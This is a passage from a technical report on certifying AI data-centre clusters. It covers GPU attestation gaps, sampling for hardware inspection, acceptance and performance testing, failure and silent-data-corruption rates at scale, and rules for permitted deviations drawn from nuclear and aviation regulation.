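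If the altered firmware were in a network card, the virtual machine would still receive the key. NVIDIA's procedure collects evidence from the processor, the GPU and the virtual machine, but not from network cards. This is reasonable for protecting a model, since the card should see only encrypted data. But to certify that the whole server matches its bill of materials, the inspector would have to check the cards separately. The validated Dell server contains three types of NVIDIA network card: BlueField-3, ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-6 Lx. NVIDIA publishes reference values for the first two, but its list of covered devices doesn't include the ConnectX-6 Lx.

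An operator also has to test whether the verifier rejects bad machines. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes attempts to start an unapproved image, change the launch settings and use a GPU outside confidential mode. The service should withhold the key each time. The partly completed profile for the Dell server lists only successful results: the virtual machine starts, attestation succeeds, the service releases a test key and the model answers requests. A verifier that approved every machine would pass all four tests, so a certifier should also ask for logs of refused attempts.

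### Checking the hardware itself

Attestation can show that a GPU is genuine without showing that it is the one the operator bought. NVIDIA's reference values for switches omit serial numbers and other device-specific details because the same values have to fit every copy. If someone swapped one genuine GPU for another with the same firmware, both would match the reference values. *PAL\*M* (2026), a research design that uses attestation to prove properties of AI models, excludes physical GPU swaps from its threat model. To detect a swap, the operator needs its own register of each chip's identity certificate, serial number and position in the rack.

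An operator can use supply-chain records to start that register before delivery. The validated server includes Dell's Secured Component Verification, which lets a customer compare the parts that arrive with a signed inventory from the factory. This can reveal a part replaced in transit, but not one altered before it reached Dell. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers of an international agreement could check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. An operator could apply the same idea to its spare parts, which tend to receive less attention than the running cluster.

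Physical inspection covers some of what remains. Scher and Thiergart propose counting the chips and checking their unique identifiers. They expect checks for tampering to be easy if the chips are designed to show visible signs of it. For other chips, an inspector may have to open the server and compare its boards with a known good example, which is slow and interrupts the cluster.

### How many nodes to inspect

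Because physical inspection is slow, inspectors usually have to choose a sample. Suppose a cluster has $N$ nodes, someone has altered $k$ of them, and an inspector examines $n$ at random. If an inspection always reveals an alteration, the chance of finding at least one altered node is:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no altered nodes. With one altered node, the formula reduces to $n/N$. The table applies the formula to the 576 nodes of an eight-unit B300 SuperPOD.

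| Altered nodes | Inspect 30 | Inspect 60 | Inspect 150 | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 26% | 548 |
| 5 | 24% | 42% | 78% | 259 |
| 20 | 66% | 89% | More than 99% | 79 |

As with deliveries of accelerators, an inspector who checks only a sample can easily miss rare alterations. This is a serious weakness against theft, because one altered node that handles the decrypted weights might be enough to steal a model. The inspector would have to open almost every node in the cluster to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the altered one.

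Inspections can also miss alterations. If an inspector notices only half of the alterations in the nodes examined, the chance of catching at least one of five altered nodes with 60 inspections falls by nearly half. The sample must also be unpredictable, because an operator who knows it in advance can prepare those nodes. The inspector should therefore draw the sample on arrival and seal the chosen nodes until the inspection.

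Software can request an attestation report from every node that supports attestation, so there is no need to sample nodes. Inspectors can then spend their time on boards, cables and power equipment, which attestation covers poorly or not at all.

### Gaps in the evidence

Ordinary cables can't produce signed reports, and power and cooling equipment may contain firmware without any means of attesting to it. NVIDIA's list for Mission Control 2.3.1 gives firmware versions for the power supplies in its GB200 and GB300 racks, with separate versions for two suppliers, but the B300 column is blank. Even where a version exists, an inspector may have to rely on what the device reports about itself. For such parts, the design can specify the supplier, require seals, and keep the equipment off networks that lead to the servers.

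Settings that legitimately vary between customers also have no published value to check against. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the published values for a server's security chip cover only measurements that stay the same across machines and configurations. For its switches, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value, so a harmful change there could go unnoticed. A design owner could partly fix this by building one approved node, recording its remaining measurements, and publishing them as reference values for that exact configuration. Firewall rules outside the server would still need a separate check.

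A matching digest also doesn't prove that the approved software is safe. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the kernel module is the only open-source part of NVIDIA's system, and the researchers had to speculate about how some other parts work. An outside certifier can confirm that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA approved, but has to rely largely on NVIDIA's claim that the firmware has no hidden functions. That may satisfy a commercial customer, though probably not a rival government.

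NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, as well as side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing or power use. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the connection between processor and GPU, and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. A certifier would have to decide which attacks the certificate covers. Researchers have shown that physical access can defeat some commercial protections of this kind. If an attacker extracted the key that signs attestation reports, a compromised server could produce reports that pass every check.

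A developer that runs its own data centre can use guards, locked racks and escorts to keep such attackers away. But in NVIDIA's design, the servers are on the customer's premises, and the customer is one of the parties the developer wants to protect the weights from. Attestation can stop the customer's administrators from reading the model through software, but the developer still has to trust the customer not to attack the hardware.

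## Testing the design and each cluster built to it

A cluster can match its bill of materials and still run slowly or produce wrong results. A cable may be faulty, a server may be in a hot part of the room, or two approved parts may interfere with each other under an untested load. The design owner tests the first cluster to find out whether the design works. Each copy then needs an acceptance test to find bad parts and installation mistakes.

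Both kinds of testing start small, because engineers can locate a fault among eight GPUs much more easily than among thousands.

| Test | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One server | Overheating, wrong BIOS settings, a weak GPU or internal link | Anything outside the server |
| Two servers | A bad network card or cable between them | Congestion and overloaded storage |
| One rack | Too little power or cooling when every server works at once | Bad links between racks |
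| Whole fabric | Broken links that matter only under heavy traffic | Wrong settings in the training software |
| Full workload | Small losses in any layer | Rare failures, and problems that appear only in larger clusters |
| Sustained run | The failure rate and the time needed to recover | Faults that develop after months of use |

### One server, then two

NVIDIA designs each of its enterprise reference architectures around a server it has certified, according to the *NVIDIA-Certified Systems Configuration Guide*. A server model must first qualify by passing heat, power, mechanical and signal tests with a particular GPU. Qualification is enough for support in production. Certification adds more than 25 software tests covering training, inference, data analysis and graphics.

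The manufacturer runs these tests in its own laboratory, and NVIDIA helps it find a configuration that passes. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Enterprise IT Workloads with NVIDIA-Certified Systems* describes three common problems: fans that run too slowly because their settings don't account for the heat from the GPUs, poor BIOS settings, and cards in the wrong slots. The tests also confirm that staff can manage the server remotely and that its security chip works, though a working chip is weak evidence that the server can resist an attacker.

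Data-centre servers also have to train a model together in pairs. NVIDIA tests the pairs with its own network equipment, although customers may install another maker's. A certificate for one GPU covers every version on general sale, so a server certified with the A100 counts as certified with both the 40 and 80 gigabyte versions. The later *NVIDIA Certification Programs Overview* adds tests of remote storage and of a cluster's health and security.

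Certification applies to a server model, so a buyer still has to test the machines that arrive. Operators commonly use a burn-in, which runs the GPUs under heavy load for a short time, and a brief NCCL test of communication between them. In *Guard* (2026), Liu, Patni and colleagues at Amazon explain why both can miss "grey nodes", which work but run slowly. If a GPU's network card fails, NCCL sends the traffic through another GPU's card without raising an alarm, so the test passes. In Amazon's cluster, this fault lengthened each training step from 8.4 seconds to 8.7. Heat also slows GPUs, but a short test may end before a badly cooled chip heats up. One GPU at 77 degrees ran at 1.38 gigahertz, while another at 50 degrees ran at 1.93.

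Amazon's engineers test a suspect server for one to two hours. They measure the sustained speed of every GPU and internal link, then run the server together with a second one. They also tried groups of four and eight servers, but pairs were enough to reveal most communication faults. The average time between failures was 6.6 hours with burn-in and NCCL tests alone, and 16.7 hours with the longer tests and continuous monitoring.

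Some faults appear only under a particular kind of load. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes A100 servers at Microsoft that ran at full speed when computing or communicating alone, but slowed down when doing both at once. A test of one server should therefore include a short training run that combines computation and communication. Among servers that had become slow, about a fifth were slow on only one of six common workloads.

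Even a good test misses some faulty servers and rejects some healthy ones. Amazon's method for identifying grey nodes missed 7.8 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 12.4 per cent of healthy nodes. Microsoft's validation system flagged 10.36 per cent of servers as defective over two years. If a similar share of the servers in an eight-unit SuperPOD were slow, or 58 of 576, a check with Amazon's error rates would catch about 53, miss 4 or 5, and reject 64 good ones. The operator should therefore retest rejected servers before returning them. The few slow servers that the check missed could still slow the whole cluster, because in training every GPU waits for the slowest.

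### Racks and the fabric

A rack test runs every server at full power at the same time. The tester can also switch off half the power equipment to check the backup supply. In the Rubin design, this would show whether the backup supply is too small for a full rack, as the published figures suggest. Racks such as NVIDIA's NVL72, in which 72 GPUs share NVLink connections, also need a test of all those connections together.

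Results from a cool site may not apply to a hot one. Xiong and colleagues found 35 times as many defective InfiniBand links in Microsoft's tropical data centres as in those at higher latitudes.

A fabric test needs many servers to exchange data at once. In one of Microsoft's experiments with 24 servers, several pairs slowed down sharply when all the pairs were communicating and more than half of a switch's spare links had failed. Testing one pair at a time would probably have missed the problem. The B300 SuperPOD's leaf switches have no spare links, so if one link to a spine breaks, the other 71 have to carry the traffic of 72.

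A cluster has too many possible routes to test them all. For example, one common method of combining results passes data around the servers in a ring, and the order of the servers determines which links the data uses. Ten servers can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. A tester can instead choose pairs of servers on the same leaf switch, on different leaf switches and in different scalable units, then run all the pairs at the same time.

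Storage needs its own test that includes every server. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs that showed no major problem in tests on two to four servers. With 60 servers, a training job took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes. The software made many small, scattered reads, which overwhelmed the part of the storage system that tracks files. Each server's traffic looked normal on its own. Engineers from five organisations compared measurements, then cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes by changing how the software divided its data and adjusting the storage.

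### The Exemplar Cloud test

A cluster may pass all these tests and still train slowly, so the next step is to train real models on it. NVIDIA launched Exemplar Cloud for this purpose in May 2025. A cloud provider runs a fixed set of workloads and has to reach at least 95 per cent of the throughput of NVIDIA's reference architecture. *NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud* reports that the company routinely finds gaps of 8 to 12 per cent between partners' clusters and its own, even with identical hardware.

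The cause is often several poor settings that each cost a few per cent. If four of them each reduce the remaining throughput by 3 per cent, the result is:

$$0.97 \times 0.97 \times 0.97 \times 0.97 \approx 0.885$$

The cluster is then 11.5 per cent too slow. It would pass with only one of these settings, at 97 per cent, but would fail with two, at 94.1 per cent.

The cloud company Nscale took the training test in June 2026, as Chowdhury (2026) describes in *Nscale achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. It ran 14 workloads on 512 GPUs at a time, NVIDIA's recommended scale, and sent the logs to NVIDIA. NVIDIA requires three sets of runs and counts only the fastest. This favours inconsistent clusters, because a cluster with only a third of its runs fast enough would still pass about 70 per cent of the time. Nscale instead ran the set eight times across 64 racks, and all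 112 runs passed.

Chowdhury equates 512 GPUs with seven racks, but seven of these 72-GPU racks hold only 504. Nscale may have used 64 GPUs in each of eight racks, since eight groups of eight racks would cover all 64 racks once. Testing every rack this way is much better evidence than one fast run, although no run would have tested the traffic between groups.

### Four clusters that fell short

NVIDIA describes four partner clusters whose problems lay in different layers of the system.

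On a GB200 cluster, each training step of DeepSeek-V3 took 12 to 14 per cent longer inside a virtual machine than on NVIDIA's reference system. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token and gives the GPUs many small tasks. A profiler showed that the host's processors spent 24 per cent of their time on one function, which handled requests to the hardware that controls which memory each device may use. All the virtual machine's requests were waiting in a single queue. Engineers enabled a feature that lets a virtual machine send them directly to the hardware, and the gap fell to within NVIDIA's tolerance. Llama 3 70B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model, had already been within 3 per cent, so the cluster would have passed a test that used only that kind of model.

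An H100 cluster trained Llama 3 70B 12 per cent more slowly than it should have. A BIOS setting kept idle processor cores partly awake, using power that the busy cores needed, so the busy cores ran at 3.0 gigahertz instead of 3.8. Changing the setting recovered about 4 per cent. In addition, 18 per cent of the training program's memory accesses went to memory attached to the wrong processor, and host software running on the same cores as the training program caused pauses of 50 to 100 milliseconds. After engineers corrected the memory placement and moved the host software to separate cores, the gap fell to 3 per cent.

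The third cluster had GB300 systems with very fast network cards. A single node performed well, but with 512 GPUs the gap was 31 per cent. The profiler showed GPUs waiting for one another's data. By default, NCCL used one queue for each connection, which wasn't enough to use the link's full bandwidth. With four queues per connection, the measured speed of one operation rose from about 28 to 61 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA warns that the same change might not help on other networks.

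NVIDIA reports that this fix cut the time per training step on its own reference cluster from 1.09 seconds to 0.83. If NVIDIA had used 1.09 seconds as the reference, a partner's cluster with the same poor setting would have scored 100 per cent. A certificate should therefore give the absolute speed as well as the percentage. It should also specify whether the percentage compares step time or throughput, because a step that takes 31 per cent longer means 24 per cent less throughput.

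The fourth cluster used B200 GPUs and was 13 to 53 per cent too slow, although the NCCL test looked normal. Engineers had run that test in the virtual machine, while the training program ran in a container inside it, where the same operations took two to four times as long. The container lacked a file describing how the GPUs and network cards connect, so NCCL inferred the layout without it and reported no error. Making the file available in the container eliminated the slowdown. Checking the settings only on the virtual machine would have missed the problem, because the correct file was present there, so acceptance tests should run in the same container as the real work.

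### When a faster setting weakens security

NVIDIA's table of fixes for the H100 cluster includes "SMT/mitigations off", which NVIDIA doesn't explain in its account of the case. SMT lets two tasks share a processor core, and turning it off can improve security. "Mitigations" almost certainly means the operating system's protections against processor flaws such as Spectre, which can let one program read another's private data. These protections reduce speed somewhat.

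Turning them off may be acceptable on a server that runs one trusted program. But this cluster used virtual machines, which cloud companies rely on to keep customers apart. An attacker who rented one might be able to read data belonging to the host or another customer.

The performance test and the security inspection should use the same frozen configuration, including the kernel's start-up options. Otherwise, a cluster could pass the first with its protections off and the second with them on, and no single configuration would have passed both. If the protections reduce the cluster's speed to 93 per cent of the reference cluster's, the design owner can either accept the lower speed or measure the reference cluster again with the same protections.

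NVIDIA's *Announcing NVIDIA Exemplar Clouds for Benchmarking AI Cloud Infrastructure*, which launched the scheme, promised that it would also evaluate security and resilience. Chowdhury presents Exemplar status as recognition of both, but the tests he describes measure only whether training runs finish, how fast they go and how consistent they are. A certifier shouldn't accept Exemplar status as evidence of security without seeing the security tests.

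### Testing inference

Exemplar Cloud has separate tests for inference. CoreWeave passed them on GB200 systems with three models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS. The tests differ mainly in the length of the request and the answer:

| Test | Tokens in the request | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 128 | 128 |
| Reasoning | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Summarising | About 8,000 | 512 |
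| Long answers | 512 | About 8,000 |
| Reading the request and writing the answer on different nodes | About 8,000 | About 1,000 |

One set of tests measures throughput in tokens per second per GPU. It uses one to four GPUs in a single node, or 32 across several nodes. Another set sends a single request through four GPUs and measures the time until the first token of the answer. CoreWeave says it met or exceeded every target but doesn't publish the targets or its results.

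Testing throughput and delay separately can be misleading. An inference server raises its throughput by processing many requests together, which makes each user wait longer. A cluster could therefore show high throughput with hundreds of users and short delays with only one, yet respond too slowly when serving hundreds. MLPerf Inference, a public benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, avoids this problem in its server test, where requests arrive at random intervals and a throughput result counts only if delays stay within set limits.

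The time to the first token matters less for long answers. At 50 tokens per second, an 8,000-token answer takes about 160 seconds, whether the first token arrives after 0.1 seconds or 1 second. An inference certificate should specify the model, its number format, the lengths of requests and answers, and the number of users. It should also set limits on the wait for the first token and the time for each later token.

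Small tests are more informative for inference than for training because different groups of GPUs can answer different requests, so one slow node delays only some users. Shared equipment, such as the storage that supplies the model to every node, still needs to be tested at full scale.

### From 512 GPUs to 100,000

NVIDIA has fully tested the B300 SuperPOD with up to 4,608 GPUs and its Rubin successor with up to 9,216. Frontier training runs use 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. A test on 512 GPUs covers about half a per cent of a 100,000-GPU cluster.

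Larger clusters also contain parts that smaller ones don't have. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, describes a cluster that spans several buildings. Its network is divided into zones, and the links between zones can carry only about a third of the traffic that the servers could send. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. A test inside one zone would not use these links. Starting NCCL's connections also took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

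Failures become much more frequent too. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every 3.1 hours. (Later papers, such as *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), often quote 2.78 hours, which appears to include planned interruptions.) Suppose that each GPU is equally likely to cause an interruption in a larger cluster, that failures are independent, and that any failure stops the job. The expected time between interruptions with 100,000 GPUs is then:

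$$\frac{54 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{419} \times \frac{16{,}384}{100{,}000} \approx 0.51 \text{ hours}$$

That is about 30 minutes. Network links alone could cause nearly as many interruptions. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of this size would have its first link failure in less than half an hour, even if links lasted five years on average.

The table below compares this result with newer data, assuming eight GPUs in each server.

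| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Time between interruptions with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs, 2025 | 4.9 | 24 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 18 minutes |

Lablup's figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 17 failures in 55 days, and some of those failures were slowdowns. The two Meta figures are hard to reconcile. If the rate from 32,000 GPUs also applied to 100,000, interruptions would come every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes. They call that number an estimate in one place and production data in another. Either the larger cluster fails nearly three times as often per server, or the two figures measure different things.

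The assumptions behind the calculation are also questionable. Failure rates vary between generations of chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as A100s. Operators can make a cluster more reliable over time. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on about 2,000 new accelerators, the longest job without a failure grew from 24 to 80 hours between March and July 2025 as engineers automated fault detection and recovery.

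Failures aren't always independent. A firmware bug at Meta made solid-state drives stop accepting new data, and every drive with that firmware could have the same fault. Problems can also be concentrated in a few bad servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

### How long a sustained run should last

A short test on a small cluster will rarely include a failure. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 512 GPUs would be interrupted about once a week, and one of 4,608 GPUs about once every 18 hours. A week-long test on 4,608 GPUs would produce about nine interruptions, but chance could easily change that count by a third. A month would produce about 40, typically varying by a sixth. A month-long test would use 3.3 million GPU-hours, so an operator might reasonably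 count the cluster's first month of real training as the test.

Testers can measure recovery by deliberately causing failures instead of waiting for them. Meta's engineers caused about 1,500 failures in jobs that used hundreds of GPUs, and their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases. A certifier could likewise disconnect cables and stop servers, then record how long the job takes to resume.

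Recovery time matters more as a cluster grows. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta's usual method, which restarts every server, took up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, that leaves only 44 per cent of the time for training. Meta's newer method restarts only the affected group of servers while the others continue, which raises the share to 80 per cent. In Lablup's cluster, loading a checkpoint typically took 31 minutes, and a cluster that needed that long but failed every 24 minutes would make hardly any progress.

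The storage requirement also changes with size. A standard approximation, the Young/Daly model, gives the best interval between checkpoints as:

$$t = \sqrt{2CM}$$

Here $C$ is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and $M$ is the average time between failures. With the slower of the two SuperPOD storage options, which saves a checkpoint in 31 seconds, a cluster of 4,608 GPUs should save about every half hour and would spend 1.5 per cent of its time saving. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs had the same save time and a failure every 50 minutes, it should save every 7 minutes and would spend about 7 per cent of its time saving. A storage system that passes at the tested size may therefore be too slow for a larger cluster.

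### Errors that raise no alarm

Some faulty chips produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Large clusters encounter it often, even though it is rare on any one chip. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would average one incident about every 19 hours. A 512-GPU test would average only one about every five months.

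Silent errors can be slow to trace. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions of their 32,000-GPU job to numerical problems and silent errors on seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly become enormous.

The loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are during training, is an unreliable warning of hardware errors. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained identical models on healthy and faulty servers. The loss stayed similar while the models' parameters drifted apart. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also reports that the loss often looks normal while errors accumulate. A certifier therefore can't conclude from a smooth loss curve that the hardware calculated correctly.

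A better test repeats a calculation with a known answer. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud company that runs a small training job on each new server and compares the output with correct values. This requires software that gives exactly the same result every time on healthy hardware. The test could also help inspectors who check compliance with an international agreement by re-running an operator's work, since a faulty GPU might otherwise make an honest operator appear to be cheating.

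These tests still miss many faulty chips, because an error may depend on the exact numbers in the calculation. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a known faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error. The same paper reports that standard diagnostic tools miss about 30 per cent of faulty GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic tests at ByteDance missed more than 60 per cent. The two teams may have used different tools or counted different faults, but at either rate a large cluster could pass with faulty chips in it.

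Many faults also develop after the acceptance test. Burn-in before deployment found only 25 per cent of the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked. Another 25 per cent appeared in the first two months, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. Operators can look for these faults during training. The detector that Lei and colleagues built checks calculations as they happen and slows training by 0.86 per cent. Designers who promise correct results should include such a detector in the design's software list, and testers should leave it on when they measure performance.

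## Deciding which deviations to permit

Few operators can build a tested design exactly as its owner published it. The building may supply too little power for a full rack, a transceiver may be out of stock, or a customer may want software that the design leaves out. Someone then has to decide whether the design's certificate still applies to the modified system.

### Six kinds of deviation

| Kind | Example | What could break | Who should decide |
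|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent part | Another maker's transceiver | Compatibility, cooling, control over firmware and suppliers | Design owner, once for each model |
| Different size | Half a scalable unit, or twice the largest tested cluster | Little in a smaller cluster; routes, storage and recovery time in a larger one | Operator within the tested range, certifier beyond it |
| Changed setting | More queues for each network connection | Speed, or a protection that the setting turns off | Operator for settings on a published list, certifier for security settings |
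| Changed version | A newer collective library | Any layer that relied on the old version | Design owner, after testing it with its neighbours |
| Added function | Remote monitoring by a supplier | Access rules and outgoing links | Design owner and certifier |
| Changed use | Training on a cluster tested for inference | The claim itself | Certifier |

Changing a single start-up option can remove a protection from every server in the cluster, even though a settings change can look like the smallest of these deviations. The kind of deviation can therefore help decide who should examine it, but it isn't a measure of how much harm the deviation could do.

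### The rules vendors apply now

NVIDIA's SuperPOD rules give buyers a lot of freedom in layout. Buyers can put fewer servers in each rack, or leave part of a scalable unit empty if they install all of that unit's switches and the cables between them.

The rules are much stricter about function and use. NVIDIA designed the SuperPOD for a single tenant with many users, who submit their work through Slurm or NVIDIA's own scheduler, Run:ai. A buyer who gives users general access to Kubernetes or adds a second tenant does so at its own risk and keeps support only for the components. NVIDIA would presumably still help with a failed network card, but if one tenant's traffic slowed another's training run, the buyer would probably have to solve the problem itself.

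Exemplar Cloud, NVIDIA's performance test for cloud providers, lets them change BIOS settings, move programs to different processor cores and adjust NCCL, the collective communications library. They can't normally change NCCL's version. In the GB300 case described earlier, tuning cut a training step on the reference cluster to 0.83 seconds, while a comparison run with a different version of NCCL took 0.76 seconds. NVIDIA attributes part of that difference to the NCCL version, but still recommended keeping the installed version.

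This rule makes clusters easier to compare, because a new version of NCCL changes the code behind all their communication. However, it is a poor guide to security. NVIDIA's fixes for another cluster included turning off processor protections, which the rule treats as tuning. But a new NCCL version that corrected a security flaw would fall outside the normal scope. A certifier needs rules based on how a change could affect the claim.

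### How reactors depart from a certified design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rules of this kind for nuclear reactors. Under Part 52 of its regulations, a company can have a reactor design certified once, and builders can then refer to it in their licence applications. The rule for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which FindLaw reproduces, sorts the design information into tiers:

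| Tier | Contents | How a plant can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Main design descriptions, site limits and acceptance tests | Only with an exemption, which the NRC must refuse if safety would fall significantly |
| Tier 2* | Selected details, such as fuel criteria, fire areas and the type of coolant pump | With NRC approval, although some details become ordinary Tier 2 once the plant first reaches full power |
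| Tier 2 | The remaining detail, which gives one acceptable way to meet Tier 1 | The plant's owner decides, unless a screening question shows that it needs a licence amendment |

For most Tier 2 changes, the owner has to answer eight screening questions. Four ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in:

- the frequency of an accident that the designers had analysed,
- the consequences of such an accident,
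- the likelihood that equipment important to safety would malfunction, or
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

Two more questions are whether the change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. The last two are whether it would alter or exceed a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and whether it would depart from the method used to evaluate safety. If any answer is yes, the owner must apply for an amendment. Separate rules cover severe accidents and aircraft strikes.

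If every answer is no, the owner can make the change without NRC approval. It must record its reasons, keep the record for as long as it holds the licence, and send the NRC a summary, every six months during construction. The evaluation applies only to that plant, so another owner has to do its own. In return, the NRC can require changes to the certified design only through a formal process with strict conditions.

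Builders first used the whole process at Vogtle 3 and 4, two AP1000 reactors in Georgia. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, by two NRC managers (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), counts 195 requests for licence amendments, 104 of which included an exemption from Tier 1, the part of the design that was supposed to change least. The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 in 2016. The NRC then set a target of 180 days, and across the whole project 63 per cent of reviews took less than that. Two requests handled under a faster process for simple cases took 46 and 63 days.

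Some of these requests had almost no bearing on safety. The designers had put whole documents into Tier 2*, so the owner needed a licence amendment even to edit a bibliography. In December 2017 the owner asked the NRC for permission to treat Tier 2* changes like ordinary Tier 2 changes unless they met certain criteria, and the NRC agreed. The owner could also ask to start a construction change before the NRC finished its review, provided it agreed to undo the work if the NRC refused the amendment.

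Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC's work didn't delay construction unnecessarily. The agency was judging itself, but it answered most requests by the date the owner asked for. The design was probably the larger problem. According to Nuclear Engineering International, work began before the design was complete, and prefabricated modules arrived unfinished or with the wrong dimensions. The owner had to request changes to wall thicknesses, the gap between buildings and the use of rooms. The project cost about $36.8 billion, compared with a 2009 estimate of $14 billion.

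A design owner for AI clusters can avoid much of this by building the first cluster before freezing the design. It should also keep the strictest tier short. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules in July 2026, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable".

Vogtle also had faults that no deviation process would have caught. In 2021 inspectors found more than 600 places in unit 3 where builders hadn't properly separated safety-related cables from others. Nobody had evaluated these faults as departures, because they were mistakes. A register of deviations covers only declared changes, so inspectors still have to look for undeclared ones.

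### How aircraft fly with broken or modified equipment

US aviation rules treat temporary faults separately from permanent modifications. By default, eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment* prohibits takeoff with broken equipment unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list. The list specifies which items may be out of order and under what conditions.

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how the agency and airlines write these lists. An FAA board turns the manufacturer's proposal into a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master but not looser. An aircraft might fly without working de-icing equipment if it stays out of icing conditions, or without a landing light if it won't fly at night. Any item related to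 airworthiness that isn't on the list has to work.

The permission also expires. Depending on the item, the airline usually has 3, 10 or 120 days to repair it, not counting the day it found the fault. For 3-day and 10-day items, the airline can extend the deadline once on its own authority, but should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Supervisors also have to review the number of postponed repairs on each aircraft.

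A company other than the aircraft's manufacturer can apply for a supplemental type certificate for a permanent modification. eCFR's *Issue of supplemental type certificates* defines this certificate as the approval of the change together with the aircraft's original certificate. The FAA therefore examines how the modification affects the original design, but not every combination with other companies' modifications.

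The installer must decide whether the new modification is compatible with those already on the aircraft. EASA, the European regulator, has the same rule. When the FAA considered stricter rules for complex modifications, it argued that an installer couldn't safely judge compatibility without the underlying design data, according to AIN's *Complex STC proposal might have wide effect* (2007). The operator of an AI cluster would have the same difficulty if its storage and network suppliers kept their test results confidential.

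### What carries over to AI clusters

Several of these rules would work for a cluster with little change. A design owner could divide its design into tiers, let operators approve minor changes themselves, and require a written reason for each one. It could also publish a master list of faults that a cluster may run with. For example, an operator might have ten days to repair a broken link between a leaf switch and a spine switch if no other link on the same leaf had failed.

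The nuclear screening questions don't work for security. They ask whether a change makes an accident more frequent, which makes sense for pumps and valves because their failures don't depend on anyone's intentions. An attacker looks for the weakest point and uses it deliberately, so a flaw on one server in a thousand can be as useful as a flaw on all of them. For a security claim, the questions should ask whether a change does any of the following:

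- gives another person or organisation access,
- adds a route into or out of the protected area,
- adds code that nobody can measure, or
- weakens a protection on which the claim relies.

Repair deadlines are also dangerous for some security equipment. Suppose the device that limits outgoing traffic fails and leaves a link running at 100 megabits per second. In three days, the shortest of the standard repair periods in aviation, an attacker could send out:

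$$10^8 \times 3 \times 86{,}400 \div 8 \approx 3.2 \text{ terabytes}$$

That is more than the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model, so the link should shut down when the limiter fails. A deadline is reasonable only when the remaining equipment still protects the weights, for example if one of two independent limiters has failed.

Nuclear reviews are also too slow for AI infrastructure. An operator might install several new driver versions in the 180 days that the NRC set as its target for one review. Urgent security patches in particular need a faster process.

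### A procedure with three outcomes

A certifier can combine these ideas into a short procedure that classifies each change as allowed and recorded, allowed after named tests, or not covered by the certificate.

1. The operator describes the change exactly, including the part, version or setting, the machines affected and the duration. "An equivalent transceiver" is too vague. The operator adds the change to its register of earlier deviations, and everyone then judges the cluster as it would be with all of them in place.
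2. The operator lists the statements in the certificate that the change could make false. If there are none, it records its reasons and goes ahead.
3. If the change alters the use, the tenants or the maximum size that the certificate names, it is outside the certificate.
4. For any other change, the design owner looks for a test that would reveal the possible damage, and sets the pass mark before anyone runs it. If the cluster passes, the change is allowed. If it fails, or if no practical test would reveal the damage, the change is outside the certificate.

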